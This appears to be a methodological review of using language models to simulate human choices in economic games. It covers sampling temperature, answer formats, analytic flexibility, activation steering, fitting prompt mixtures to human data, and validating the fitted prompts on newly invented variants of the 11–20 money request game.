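Temperature changes how a program draws from the model's probabilities. If the model gives option i the probability pᵢ, then at temperature T the program draws it with probability

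pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

At a temperature of 1, a model chooses each option with the probability it computed. Lower temperatures favour the most likely option, and higher ones make the options more equally likely. For example, if a model playing the dictator game gives $50 with a probability of 80%, $30 with 15% and nothing with 5% at a temperature of 1, it would give $50 more often at a lower temperature and less often at a higher one.

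| Temperature | Gives $50 | Gives $30 | Gives nothing | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | $50.00 |
| 0.5 | 96.2% | 3.4% | 0.4% | $49.14 |
| 1 | 80% | 15% | 5% | $44.50 |
| 2 | 59.4% | 25.7% | 14.9% | $37.43 |
| Extremely high | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | $26.67 |

Now suppose that 40% of real people give $50, 20% give $30 and 40% give nothing, for an average of $26. If the model assigns a higher probability to $30 than to $0, no temperature can reproduce this, because temperature never changes how the options rank by probability. An extremely high temperature brings the average close to $26, but only because it makes the three amounts almost equally likely.

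People also differ from one another in consistent ways. Someone who keeps all the money in one game is probably more likely to keep it in another. When a program draws each answer separately from the same prompt, a selfish answer in the first game doesn't make a selfish answer in the next more likely. Raising the temperature therefore adds random variation but not this consistency, and at high settings it also produces unusable text.

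Wang and colleagues measured how much four models' answers varied in five decisions from economic games. For each decision, they divided the standard deviation of the answers by the range of possible answers, then averaged the results. The average was 0.231 for people, 0.054 for GPT-4o and only 0.030 for DeepSeek-V3. The small Llama-3.1-8B came close to people, at 0.218, yet it failed the study's test of human likeness in two games, more than any other model. GPT-4o passed in every game. The test repeatedly draws one human answer and one model answer and compares how common each is among people. A model that always gives the most common human answer can never lose this comparison, so passing the test is not evidence that a model's answers vary as people's do.

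In separate tests, Wang and colleagues found that varying the temperature between 0 and 1 did not affect how consistent the models' economic choices were. They recommend using the developer's default temperature, or 1 if there is none. But the defaults for their four models were 1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, so a researcher who follows this advice compares models at different temperatures. Running all of them at 1 avoids this and leaves the models' probabilities unchanged.

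### Single answers, distributions and the form of the question

Sampling many answers to a prompt works with any model. Reading the answer probabilities, as Zhang and colleagues did, takes only one run, but the developer has to make them available and the answer has to fit into one token. Reading probabilities also works less well for a model that reasons before answering, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning the model happened to write. The researcher therefore needs to average over many chains of reasoning.

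A researcher can instead ask the model to state the distribution, such as by asking, "Of 100 people playing this game, how many would give $0, $30 and $50?" The model is then forecasting what a group will do instead of playing as one of its members. It might answer 40, 20 and 40 even if it almost always gives $50 when it plays. A stated distribution can therefore avoid the narrow spread of sampled answers. But it contains no individuals, so it can't show whether the people who give nothing in one game also give nothing in another. For a famous game, the model may also just repeat published results.

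The order of the options can also matter. If a model tends to pick the first option and the prompt always lists "keep everything" first, the simulated population will look too selfish. Randomising the order and labels, as Phelps and Russell did, turns this bias into noise that averages out. Order can affect human participants too, so a simulation of a study with a fixed order should also include a run in that order.

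Wang and colleagues compared open answers with multiple choice. In most of their games, the models either named any number from 0 to 100 or chose from 21 options in steps of five. Switching the format changed the average decision significantly in 55% of the combinations of model and decision. Assigning a persona did so in 36% of cases.

Format also affected how consistent the smaller models' choices were. When the 25 questions about dividing points appeared in a single prompt instead of one after another, Qwen2.5-7B's consistency score on the risky choices fell from 0.980 to 0.739. The scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 hardly changed. Wang and colleagues recommend open answers and separate questions. For reproducing a particular human study, though, copying the format its participants saw makes more sense.

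### How far defensible choices move the result

Researchers can get many different results depending on which reasonable settings they choose. Psychologists call this analytic flexibility, and it causes false findings in human research when scientists try several analyses and publish the one that worked. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) measured the size of this problem in simulated surveys.

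The first study used data from 85 people who had answered two questionnaires. One measured the belief that people generally get what they deserve, and the other compared gut feelings towards Black and White Americans. Cummins simulated these people with nine models, varying the temperature or amount of reasoning, the amount of demographic information, and whether the questions came all at once, one questionnaire at a time, or one by one. These choices produced 252 configurations, most of which a researcher could easily defend.

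Among the real participants, the correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26. In the simulations it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so a researcher could have reported a strong positive relationship, a clear negative one or none at all, depending on the configuration. The most accurate configuration used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and gave a correlation of 0.24. Changing only the temperature gave 0.17 at 0, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

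No configuration did well on every measure, and those that ranked individual participants more accurately tended to estimate the correlation between the questionnaires less accurately. Even the best ranking was weak, with simulated and real scores correlating at 0.40 on one questionnaire and 0.22 on the other.

Some of this spread is chance, because 85 people are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the human value runs from 0.05 to 0.45. When Cummins repeatedly split the real participants into two halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The simulated correlations typically differed from the human value by 0.26, only slightly more. The study therefore shows that the choice of settings can determine the conclusion, but not that simulations are much less accurate than a small human sample.

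The second study addresses part of this objection with a larger sample. Cummins used 66 configurations to simulate 500 respondents from the 2016 election survey that Argyle and colleagues had used. For each pair of questions, such as party and church attendance, Cummins calculated how strongly the answers were associated among the real respondents and in the simulation. In the original GPT-3 simulation, the correlation between the real and simulated associations was 0.72. Among the 53 configurations that produced enough usable answers, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

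The best configuration used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5, a setting that had performed poorly in the first study. Newer models had no general advantage in either study. A researcher therefore can't assume that settings that worked in someone else's paper will work in a new study.

Choosing the best settings on human data helps only if there is enough of it. Cummins selected the best configuration on half of the participants and tested it on the other half. In the first study, the selected configuration nearly matched the human correlation on the first half (0.169 against 0.165), but on the second half it gave −0.02 against a human value of 0.357. With the 500 survey respondents, the selected configuration's score fell only from 0.877 to 0.804.

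Cummins advises researchers to settle several things before they see the main result, and ideally to register them publicly:

- what the simulation is for, and which feature of human behaviour it has to reproduce
- which human data will serve as the benchmark, and which part of it to keep back for a final test
- which configurations are reasonable, and how to choose among them.

The report should then show the results of all these configurations, including those that failed. It should also give the exact model version, the complete prompts, the temperature, the amount of reasoning, the answer format and the number of runs. It should include refusals and unusable answers, because dropping them can change who remains in the simulated sample. Only four of the 12 published experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed reported how often this happened.

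### Steering the model from inside

Activation steering alters a model's behaviour without changing the prompt or the settings. It changes the numbers that the model computes while processing the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, each token passes through 32 layers, and after every layer the model represents it as a list of 4,096 numbers called activations. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to these activations.

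One common way to find the vector, which *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) describes, is to run the model on texts that show a behaviour and on texts that don't, then subtract the average activations:

v = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it)

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activations and h′ the steered ones. The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α steers the model in the opposite direction. The method assumes that models represent many concepts as directions, so that moving the activations along a concept's direction makes that concept more prominent. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) notes that it is still unclear precisely why this works.

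Zhang and colleagues used a more selective version in their study of the dictator game. They started with the difference in activations between the "generous" and "selfish" prompts. They then used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break this difference into features, which are simpler patterns that often have a recognisable meaning. They kept features that pointed the same way in nine pairs of prompts with different sums and wordings, such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". The steering vector combined 655 of the strongest, each weighted by how much its activity differed between the two original prompts. Adding this vector under a neutral prompt moved the model's gifts towards an equal split when α was positive and towards zero when it was negative.

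#### Jumps and gradual change

Steering can produce small changes in behaviour that are hard to get by prompting. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) offered Llama-3.3-70B a choice between 50 tokens for certain and a 50% chance of a prize that varied in size. Without a persona, the model began to gamble when the prize reached about 125 tokens. Describing the model as "barely risky" changed nothing, but describing it as "slightly risky" made it gamble for a prize of only 20 to 25 tokens, less than the 50 it could have taken for certain. By adjusting the strength of a steering vector, Fan and colleagues could set the prize at which the model began to gamble almost anywhere between 30 and 200 tokens, with an average error of about two.

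Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, found the same contrast when a model chose between a stock market fund and US government bonds. Telling the model to be 10%, 20% or 30% more risk-averse made the probability of choosing bonds jump, while steering changed it gradually. The jumps also appeared with GPT-5.5, a much more capable model, and with smaller percentage steps.

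This is partly because a model's probabilities depend continuously on its activations, so a small enough change in α always has a small effect. But there are no intermediate steps between the words "barely" and "slightly", and a model may not treat "20%" as twice "10%".

Prompts may also change more than the researcher intended. Chen and colleagues asked their model to choose between two projects with the same risk, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million. Risk aversion gives no reason to prefer the $7 million project, but the model picked it when the instruction to be risk-averse was strong enough. When they used steering instead, the model chose the better project at every strength they tried. Activity related to capital budgeting fell under the prompt, which suggests that the instruction changed more than the model's attitude to risk.

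The advantage of steering depends on the task and on the quality of the prompt. In the ultimatum game, Fan and colleagues showed the model six worked examples and varied how many of them showed a player accepting the offer. This gradually moved the smallest offer the model would accept from about 10 to 40 tokens. The same technique had almost no effect on the gamble. When the task was to think of creative uses for a brick, asking the model to reason first improved its ideas much more than steering did. A researcher can also make a simulated population change gradually by adjusting the weights in a mixture of prompts, even if each prompt on its own produces an extreme answer.

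#### How far a direction carries over

Zhang and colleagues applied their vector from the dictator game to other games without recalculating it. In the trust game, the model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with positive steering and 2.8% with negative steering. Contributions in the public goods game also rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering. As a check, the researchers steered the model while it answered three short reasoning puzzles with numerical answers. These answers barely changed, so the vector doesn't simply push all numbers up or down.

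This is good evidence that Llama uses some of the same internal features in several social decisions, but it is less clear that "altruism" is the right name for them. In the ultimatum game, positive steering raised both the model's offers and the minimum it would accept as a responder. A purely generous responder would accept lower offers. A preference for equal shares fits both results better, and it also fits the dictator game, where positive steering moved gifts towards an even split.

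Other attempts at steering have been less successful. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports that steering towards altruism raised a model's average gift in the dictator game from $15 to up to $55 out of $100, but steering away from it did not reliably make the model more selfish. Altruism and selfishness may therefore be separate directions, not opposite ends of one. Strong steering also made the answers less varied, and sometimes the model's stated reasoning no longer matched its choice. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* cites several studies in which steering had unreliable effects or backfired.

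#### Control without likeness

A smooth response to α shows that the researcher can control the model, but it is not evidence that the model resembles people. Zhang and colleagues calculated their vector entirely from Llama's reactions to two prompts, so it reflects what the model associates with the words "generous" and "selfish". Because no human choices went into the vector, an investment of 43.2% is not an estimate of what a generous person would invest.

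The model behaves oddly even without steering. It gives away 46.4% of its money in the dictator game, where it can get nothing back, but invests only 16.4% in the trust game, where the other player may return a profit. Steering changes both percentages, but the changes don't explain why the unsteered model gives away more than it invests.

In *Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation*, Ma (2026) extracts directions for variables such as gender from a model playing the dictator game, and removes the overlap between them so that each can be changed separately. Experiments of this kind can show that a direction represents a concept inside the model and affects its decisions. Testing whether the resulting behaviour is like that of real men and women requires a comparison with human data.

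Steering also requires access to a model's activations, which developers of commercial models rarely give to outsiders. A single steering strength still produces only one kind of simulated person, so simulating a population would require a mixture of strengths fitted to human data, just as prompting requires a mixture of prompts.

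## Fitting prompts to human data

*Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) compared several large, ready-made sets of personas with real data on personality traits, and found that they did somewhat better than a random baseline but remained far from the real distribution. A researcher who wants to simulate a population and has some human data can instead use it to decide which prompts to include and how often to use each one. Manning and Horton describe two ways to do this, which they call selection and construction.

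### Selection: weighting a list of prompts

In selection, the researcher writes a list of candidate prompts and runs the model many times with each, in a setting for which human answers exist. A computer then looks for the mixture whose pooled answers come closest to the human ones:

min over w of d(P, Σ_θ w_θ P̂_θ), subject to Σ_θ w_θ = 1 and w_θ ≥ 0.

P is the human distribution, P̂_θ is the distribution of the model's answers under prompt θ, and d is a distance such as Wasserstein distance or KL divergence. The two constraints make the weights w_θ proportions, so a weight of 0.3 means that 30% of the simulated people receive that prompt. The researcher generates each set of answers only once, because the search for weights reuses them. The problem is convex with either of these distances, so the search can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the best solution.

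A mixture can't contain an answer that none of its prompts produces. Suppose people offer $6, $7, $8 and $9 equally often in a $20 dictator game, and a researcher has only two candidate prompts, one that always gives nothing and one that always gives $10. Putting 75% of the weight on the second prompt matches the human average of $7.50, but the Wasserstein distance from the human distribution is $3.00. Putting all the weight on the second prompt raises the average to $10 but reduces the distance to $2.50. No other weighting gives a smaller distance, so the researcher needs different prompts to get a closer fit.

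Manning and Horton applied selection to the 11–20 money request game, which Arad and Rubinstein published in 2012. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Economists call the number of such steps a player's level of reasoning. Of the 108 students who played, 62% asked for 18 or 17, which are levels 2 and 3. Without a persona, GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87% of its runs.

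The ten candidate prompts described players with different levels of reasoning, and five of them received some weight.

| Description of the player | Weight |
|---|---|
| Varies between levels 1, 2 and 3 | 46.9% |
| Varies between levels 0 and 5 | 33.9% |
| Picks randomly among the lower numbers | 11.4% |
| Level 0, takes the largest guaranteed amount | 6.5% |
| Varies between levels 0 and 4 | 1.3% |

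The KL divergence from the students' choices fell from 2.7 for the baseline model to 0.3 for the mixture. This is a large improvement on a measure that Manning and Horton did not fit directly, since they chose the weights by comparing cumulative distributions. But the baseline model received only the rules, while the prompts in the mixture also came with a request to reason through the game first, so the two conditions differ in more than the description of the player.

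The weights don't measure how many students reasoned at each level, because several prompts overlap so much that quite different weights might fit the data almost as well. The prompt for levels 0 to 5 received 33.9% and the one for levels 0 to 4 received 1.3%, although they differ by a single level.

Manning and Horton cite a 2024 method by Leng, Sang and Agarwal for calibrating samples of simulated people as another application of selection. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation*, extended the idea to free text and let the weights depend on the task. Critics, for example, may write a larger share of the reviews of an art-house film than of an action film. Their model is

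p(y | x) = Σₖ πₖ Σⱼ Ωₖⱼ p_LM(y | gₖ, xⱼ, yⱼ, x).

For a task x, such as reviewing a particular film, the program draws a persona gₖ with probability πₖ. It then draws a real example, consisting of an earlier task xⱼ and a person's response yⱼ, with probability Ωₖⱼ. Both go into the prompt, and the language model writes the response y. A small separate network computes both sets of probabilities from x. Bui and colleagues trained this network, but not the language model, to make the real responses as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising KL(P ‖ Q). When the model had to predict a response during training, they removed that response from the pool of examples so that the model could not copy it.

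On four collections of reviews and news articles, the generated texts resembled real ones more closely than those of competing methods did. By one measure, the distance between generated and real texts was on average 58% lower than for the best competing method. The training and test texts came from the same collections, so these results don't show how well the method works on other kinds of text.

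### Construction: tuning the numbers in a prompt

In construction, the researcher writes one template with blanks for numbers, such as "On a scale from 1 to 10, your self-interest is φ₁ and your dislike of inequality is φ₂." The researcher then searches for the numbers that minimise d(P, P̂_θ(φ)), the distance between the human answers and the model's answers under the completed prompt.

Many optimisation methods follow a gradient, which shows what small change to the numbers would reduce the error fastest. A researcher who sees only a model's sampled answers has no gradient to follow, so Manning and Horton recommend searches that don't need one. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the best values so far and makes random changes to them. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the errors observed so far, then tries values where the predicted error is low or the prediction is still uncertain.

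Manning and Horton used Bayesian optimisation on six of the two-option dictator games that Horton and colleagues had also given to models. The template contained scores from 1 to 10 for efficiency (a preference for the largest combined payoff), self-interest and dislike of inequality. One set of scores describes only one kind of person, so they created three simulated players and tuned all nine numbers together. They tried five random settings, then 15 that the search proposed. The best one had these scores:

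| | Efficiency | Self-interest | Dislike of inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Player 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Player 3 | 1 | 10 | 2 |

The average gap between the share of people and the share of simulated players choosing each option fell from 0.42 to 0.20. Each player has a thousand possible score combinations, which gives about 167 million different trios, so the best of 20 is unlikely to be the best overall. The scores are also hard to read as descriptions of people, because the search selects them only for how closely the model's choices match people's. The first player, for example, has the maximum score for both self-interest and dislike of inequality, which conflict in many of these games.

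Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, combined the two methods. They put scores from 1 to 5 for up to five traits into a template, giving 3,125 prompts when all five were used, and then chose weights for the prompts. The human data came from 78,657 people who played one or more of ten roles in classic games, mostly in classrooms. Three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust) were enough to match the distribution of human choices closely in most roles, and a fourth and fifth added little. But Jackson and colleagues fitted new weights for every role, so a close match shows that some mixture of these prompts can reproduce the choices in that role. Finding one mixture that works in all ten is much harder.

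### Overfitting to a setting

A prompt can fit human data perfectly and still be useless elsewhere. Manning and Horton explain this with the $20 dictator game from the first section, in which eight people offer 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9 dollars and the baseline model offers only 3 or 4. For the calculation, assume eight baseline offers, five of $3 and three of $4. To compute the Wasserstein distance, pair the offers in order and average the differences:

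(3 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 5) / 8 = 4.125 dollars.

Now consider two prompts. "Choose randomly between 6 and 9" makes the model offer each of the four amounts equally often, so its distance from the human offers is zero. Suppose that "You are self-interested but fair" happens to produce the same offers. Manning and Horton measure a prompt's improvement over the baseline as

Δ = d(P, P̂₀) − d(P, P̂_θ),

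where P̂₀ is the baseline distribution. Here Δ is 4.125 for both prompts, and nothing in the $20 data favours one over the other.

With $5 to divide, only the second prompt makes sense, because the first calls for offers larger than the whole sum. Suppose that people in this smaller game offer $1 or $2, equally often. A model that obeyed the first prompt would be $6 away from the human offers on average. A model told to be "self-interested but fair" can scale its offers down. If it kept to the same proportions, 30 to 45%, it would offer between $1.50 and $2.25.

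The usual protection against overfitting is to split the data at random, fit the prompt on one half and test it on the other. In this example each half might contain the offers 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the random-number prompt would pass perfectly. Any other split would also favour it over the baseline, because every offer in both halves comes from a game with $20. A random split detects a different mistake, fitting the chance features of a particular sample, as happened in Cummins's smaller survey simulation. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between testing whether a pattern recurs in new participants in the same experiment and testing whether it survives new rules or incentives.

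Manning and Horton therefore fit a prompt in one setting and check it in another, and keep it only if Δ is positive in both. They derive the idea from invariant risk minimisation, a method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed for machine learning. Imagine a program that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. It may learn to recognise the ground instead of the animal. Photographs from several places, with different mixtures of backgrounds, can expose the error, because the link between background and animal changes from place to place while the link between shape and animal stays the same. Formally, the method looks for a representation Φ of the input for which a single predictor w is the best one in every environment e:

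w ∈ argmin over v of R_e(v ∘ Φ), for all e,

where R_e is the average error in environment e and v stands for any predictor that uses the representation. In the dictator game, the $20 and $5 versions are the environments. The amount in dollars corresponds to the background, and the share of the total corresponds to the animal's shape.

Manning and Horton adopt this principle but don't solve the formal problem. When they fit a prompt to several settings at once, as in the six dictator games, they minimise its average error. This makes it harder for a prompt to succeed by merely stating the right answers, since it would have to state them for every game. But the average error can be low even when the error in one game is large, so researchers should also check the error in each game.

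The 11–20 game is a real case of overfitting to a setting. Manning and Horton wrote ten prompts of the form "You always pick 11", one for each allowed number, and weighted them to match the students' choices. Because every possible answer had its own prompt, the fit was perfect, as it would have been for any data. They then tested this mixture, the reasoning-level mixture and the baseline on two variants that Arad and Rubinstein had also run with students. In the "cycle" variant, a player can also win the bonus by asking for 20 when the other asks for 11. In the "costless" variant, every request below 20 guarantees the same 17 shekels, so undercutting further costs nothing.

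| KL divergence from human choices | Original game (fitted) | Costless | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Mixture of reasoning levels | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Mixture of fixed numbers | 0 | worse than baseline | worse than baseline |

In both variants, the students' most common request rose to 19. The mixture of fixed numbers kept giving the answers from the original game, while the mixture of reasoning levels adapted to the new rules. The baseline model's score also improved, but only because the students had moved towards the number it almost always chose. A better score in a second setting can be a coincidence, so checking against several settings is safer than checking against one.

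Construction also did well in a similar test. Manning and Horton had the three simulated players fitted on the dictator games play 20 two-stage games, in which the first player either accepts a division or lets the second player choose between two others. For the first player's choices, the average gap from human choices was 0.17, compared with 0.52 for the baseline. For the second player's choices, it was 0.15, compared with 0.29. The fitted players were closer to people than the baseline was in 31 of the 40 decisions.

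Jackson and colleagues ran the check on individuals who had played at least five game roles. They chose the trait scores that best matched a person's choices in all roles but one, then predicted the choice in the remaining role. The average error was 1.11 times that of a conventional machine-learning model, which had the advantage of training on other people's choices in that role. Predicting with a randomly drawn person's choice gave 1.43 times the error. The 1.11 figure is somewhat optimistic because it uses whichever number of traits worked best in each role.

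Researchers have to judge how different the second setting should be. Almost any prompt would pass in a $19 dictator game, while a good one could fail in a game that involves entirely different motives. The choice is hard in Manning and Horton's own example, where the eventual goal is to predict a public goods game in which three players have $5 each and the experimenter triples the common pot before dividing it equally. Players get back every dollar they contribute, so contributing costs them nothing, whereas in a dictator game they lose every dollar they give away. Passing at both $20 and $5 therefore shows that a prompt works when the stakes change, but not that it works when giving costs nothing.

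The second setting also becomes less useful as a test with repeated use. If a researcher rewrites the candidate prompts every time they fail there, the data from that setting become part of the fitting. A fair final test then needs a setting that was not used to choose the prompts.

### Drawing candidates from theory

Validation can reject bad prompts, but researchers still need a way to come up with good ones. Manning and Horton recommend basing prompts on economic or psychological theories that already explain behaviour in several settings. Theories about individual choices are easy to turn into instructions. For instance, a theory of inequality aversion becomes an instruction to value one's own earnings but dislike getting far more than others. The theory narrows the search for prompts and gives the researcher a reason, before seeing any results, to expect the prompt to work in other settings.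 Because the prompt is in plain language, the researcher can also judge whether it makes sense in a new setting.

In related work on finance, Yee and Koh (2026) found that four models without profiles showed weaker loss aversion and less herding (following other investors) than people. Profiles based on behavioural theory raised both to human levels or beyond. Because a theory-based profile may shift behaviour in the right direction but by the wrong amount, the candidates still need fitting.

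To test whether theory matters, Manning and Horton also tried candidates unrelated to strategic reasoning. Given 20 historical figures, the selection method put 89% of the weight on Julius Caesar, and the KL divergence in the original 11–20 game fell only from 2.7 to 2.16. With Myers-Briggs personality types, it fell to 2.36. Both mixtures did worse than the baseline in the two variants. For the dictator games, they replaced the three motives in the template with fondness for the sitcom *New Girl*, passion for taxidermy and swimming ability. No combination the search tried came closer to human choices than the baseline did.

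Jackson and colleagues found that irrelevant "placebo" traits, such as a liking for the colour orange or the amount of milk in one's coffee, can also improve the fit. When they matched individuals across games, the best single placebo trait fitted people substantially better than no trait. The researchers chose the best-fitting score for each person, so any trait that made the model's answers vary gave them more answers to choose from. The benefit levelled off quickly as they added placebo traits, and with two or more traits, the economic ones fitted best. A better fit than the no-trait baseline is therefore weak evidence for a theory, and a placebo fitted in the same way is a more informative comparison.

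Even that comparison is lenient, because doing better than a Julius Caesar prompt shows only that relevant prompts work better than irrelevant ones, not that they need to come from a formal theory. A harder test would compare the theory-based prompts with sensible descriptions written by people who know the game but not the theory, such as "You try to guess what the other player will do and stay just below it."

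The main weakness of the approach, which Manning and Horton acknowledge, is that a researcher can put one theory into words in many ways. Inequality aversion shows how much the wording leaves open. A simple version of the theory gives a player the utility

u = x − β · max(x − y, 0),

where x is the player's own payoff, y is the other player's and β is the strength of the aversion. In a dictator game, each dollar given away costs the player one dollar and narrows the gap by two. A player who maximises u therefore gives half if β is above ½ and nothing if it is below. Apart from an exact tie at ½, the formula never recommends giving $6 to $9 out of $20. A version in which the discomfort grows faster as the gap widens can recommend those amounts. The phrase "self-interested but fair" is compatible with both, so it is the model that settles on an amount, perhaps from what it has read about dictator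 games. If the prompt then predicts well, the credit belongs partly to the model's general knowledge. If it fails, the theory may be wrong, or another wording might have worked.

More than one theory may also apply to a setting, and it's often unclear where a theory stops applying. Researchers can limit their freedom by fixing several wordings in advance and reporting how each performs. They also need to check whether the theory came from the data used to validate the prompts. Arad and Rubinstein had used the students' choices in all three versions of the 11–20 game to conclude that the players were a mix of levels 0 to 3 and random choosers. The results of the two validation games had therefore shaped the theory before Manning and Horton used it to write their candidate prompts. GPT-4o may also have encountered the published study in its training data. Manning and Horton later avoided both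 problems by running games invented after the prompts were fixed, with new participants.

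## Testing fitted prompts on games nobody has played before

A game invented after the researcher has fixed a prompt is a fair test of that prompt, because nobody can have tuned the prompt to the results and the model can't have read them. Manning and Horton ran such tests with thousands of new participants. Most of their games are based on the 11–20 money request game, in which language models had already done badly.

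### Levels of reasoning in the 11–20 game

*The 11-20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) studies how many steps ahead people think about each other, using a game in which two players each ask for 11 to 20 shekels. Each player receives the amount they ask for, plus 20 more shekels if their request is exactly one less than the other player's.

In level-k reasoning, the theory behind the game, a level-0 player follows a simple rule without considering the other player, and here asks for 20. Each higher level asks for one shekel less than the level below. Against a level-0 player, a level-1 player asks for 19 and earns 19 + 20 = 39 shekels, whereas asking for 20 would earn 20. A level-2 player asks for 18 and earns 38 against a level-1 player. A player's level depends on beliefs about others as well as on skill. Someone who could think ten steps ahead should still ask for 19 if they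 expect the other player to ask for 20.

The undercutting never settles, because the best reply to 11 is to go back to 20. Both players therefore have to randomise in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Every request from 15 to 20 then earns 20 shekels on average. For example, a request of 17 guarantees 17 shekels and wins the 20-shekel bonus in the 15% of cases in which the other player requests 18, so it earns an average of 17 + 0.15 × 20 = 20.

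| Share making each request | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 11–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of reasoning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6–9 |
| Nash equilibrium, original game | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Students, original game | 6% | 12% | 30% | 32% | 6% | 1% | 13% |
| Students, cycle variant | 13% | 47% | 22% | 10% | 4% | 0% | 3% |
| Students, costless variant | 15% | 40% | 21% | 9% | 4% | 4% | 8% |

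Arad and Rubinstein found that almost all the students used at most three levels of reasoning. Thinking further would not have earned them more, because a request of 17 would have earned the most on average against these students, 23 shekels. But a single request is weak evidence about one person's reasoning, since a player can also arrive at 17 by guessing. In the model that best fitted the students' choices, 32% of players chose at random.

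### Language models in the same game

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two versions of Claude 3 and four Llama models on the game in early 2024, running each model 1,000 times. Most of the advanced models asked for 19 or 20, while the students' most common request was 17. GPT-3.5 spread its requests over every level, more widely than people did. All eight models' distributions differed significantly from the students', and larger models were not reliably closer.

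The team then tried most of the usual ways to make a model's answers more human.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning, or adding "take a deep breath" or an emotional appeal | Very little effect on the largest models; some smaller ones changed, but not towards people |
| Naming the player "human" or "rational", or translating the prompt | Large shifts in some models; GPT-4 reasoned less deeply in Chinese than in English |
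| Adding the demographics of 143 US participants | Answers no more varied and no more human |
| Showing three worked examples | Requests clustered around the examples |
| Giving GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the original study to consult | Closer to the students, but still significantly different |
| Training models further on the students' choices and reasons | Only GPT-4o became statistically indistinguishable from the students |

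GPT-4o's success means little, because the team trained it on the same choices they then compared it with. Lee, who co-wrote the study, adds in the talk *Can AI Stand in for Your Consumers?* (2026) that the retrained model failed on a simple variation of the game. Centaur, a model trained on many psychology experiments, made varied requests, but they didn't match the students' either.

Both Claude models sometimes got the rules wrong, giving the bonus to the player who asked for one shekel more. Those answers provide no evidence about how deeply the models reason. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus also gave the same answers in the cycle and costless variants as in the original, although people's choices changed in both. Gao and colleagues write that people's choices did not change significantly in the costless variant, but the share of students asking for 19 rose from 12% to 40%.

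To check for memorisation, the team asked each model 100 times to reproduce a game's instructions. The models succeeded 75 to 100% of the time for the beauty contest, a famous game in which players try to guess two-thirds of the group's average number, but almost never for the 11–20 game. Earlier studies had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest, and Gao and colleagues suspect that memory helped. However, a model that can't recite the rules may still have learned from the study. Lee cites evidence that simple prompting misses much of what models have memorised.

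Gao and colleagues did not test a mixture of prompts for different levels of reasoning. Manning and Horton's baseline model, which nearly always asked for 19, reproduced Gao and colleagues' main finding. Manning and Horton argue that a demographic description fails because it doesn't tell the model how to reason in a strategic game. The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest, although the two teams draw very different lessons about using simulations.

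### Four new versions of the game

Manning and Horton had already tested mixtures of reasoning levels, historical figures, Myers-Briggs types and fixed numbers, and found that only the mixture of reasoning levels beat the baseline in both the costless and cycle variants. This was a demanding test because the students' choices differed so much between games. The KL divergence between their choices in the original game and in the variant was 1.26 for costless and 1.00 for cycle.

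Manning and Horton then wrote four new games. In three, players choose a number from 1 to 10, receive that many points, and can win a bonus of 10 points under rules like those of the original, cycle or costless game. In the fourth, the numbers run only from 1 to 7. They preregistered the design and the prompts, collected all the models' answers, and only then recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of 1,000 recruits, 955 passed a check. Each earned $1 and had a 10% chance of also receiving their points in dollars.

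The fitted mixture's KL divergence from people's choices was 53 to 73% lower than the baseline's. It was lowest in the 1–7 game, at 0.16. Each rival mixture did no better than the baseline in at least two of the four games. The fixed-number prompts no longer made sense, since they told the model to pick a number from 11 to 20 in games that ended at 10 or 7.

The students' choices, shifted down by ten, were a harder comparison. The fitted mixture predicted the new participants better than those choices did in the 1–10 versions of the original and cycle games, and in one case its KL divergence was half as large. In the basic game, the new participants most often chose 8, while the students' most common choice, after the shift, was 7. A fixed population of level-k reasoners would have played the old and new games identically apart from the shift. The incentives may explain some of the difference,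 because moving down by one costs one unit in both games, but the bonus is 20 units in the old game and only 10 in the new one. The participants also came from a different population, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The improvement depends partly on the measure. By Wasserstein distance, which counts near misses as smaller errors, the baseline was slightly closer to people's choices than the fitted mixture was in the costless game.

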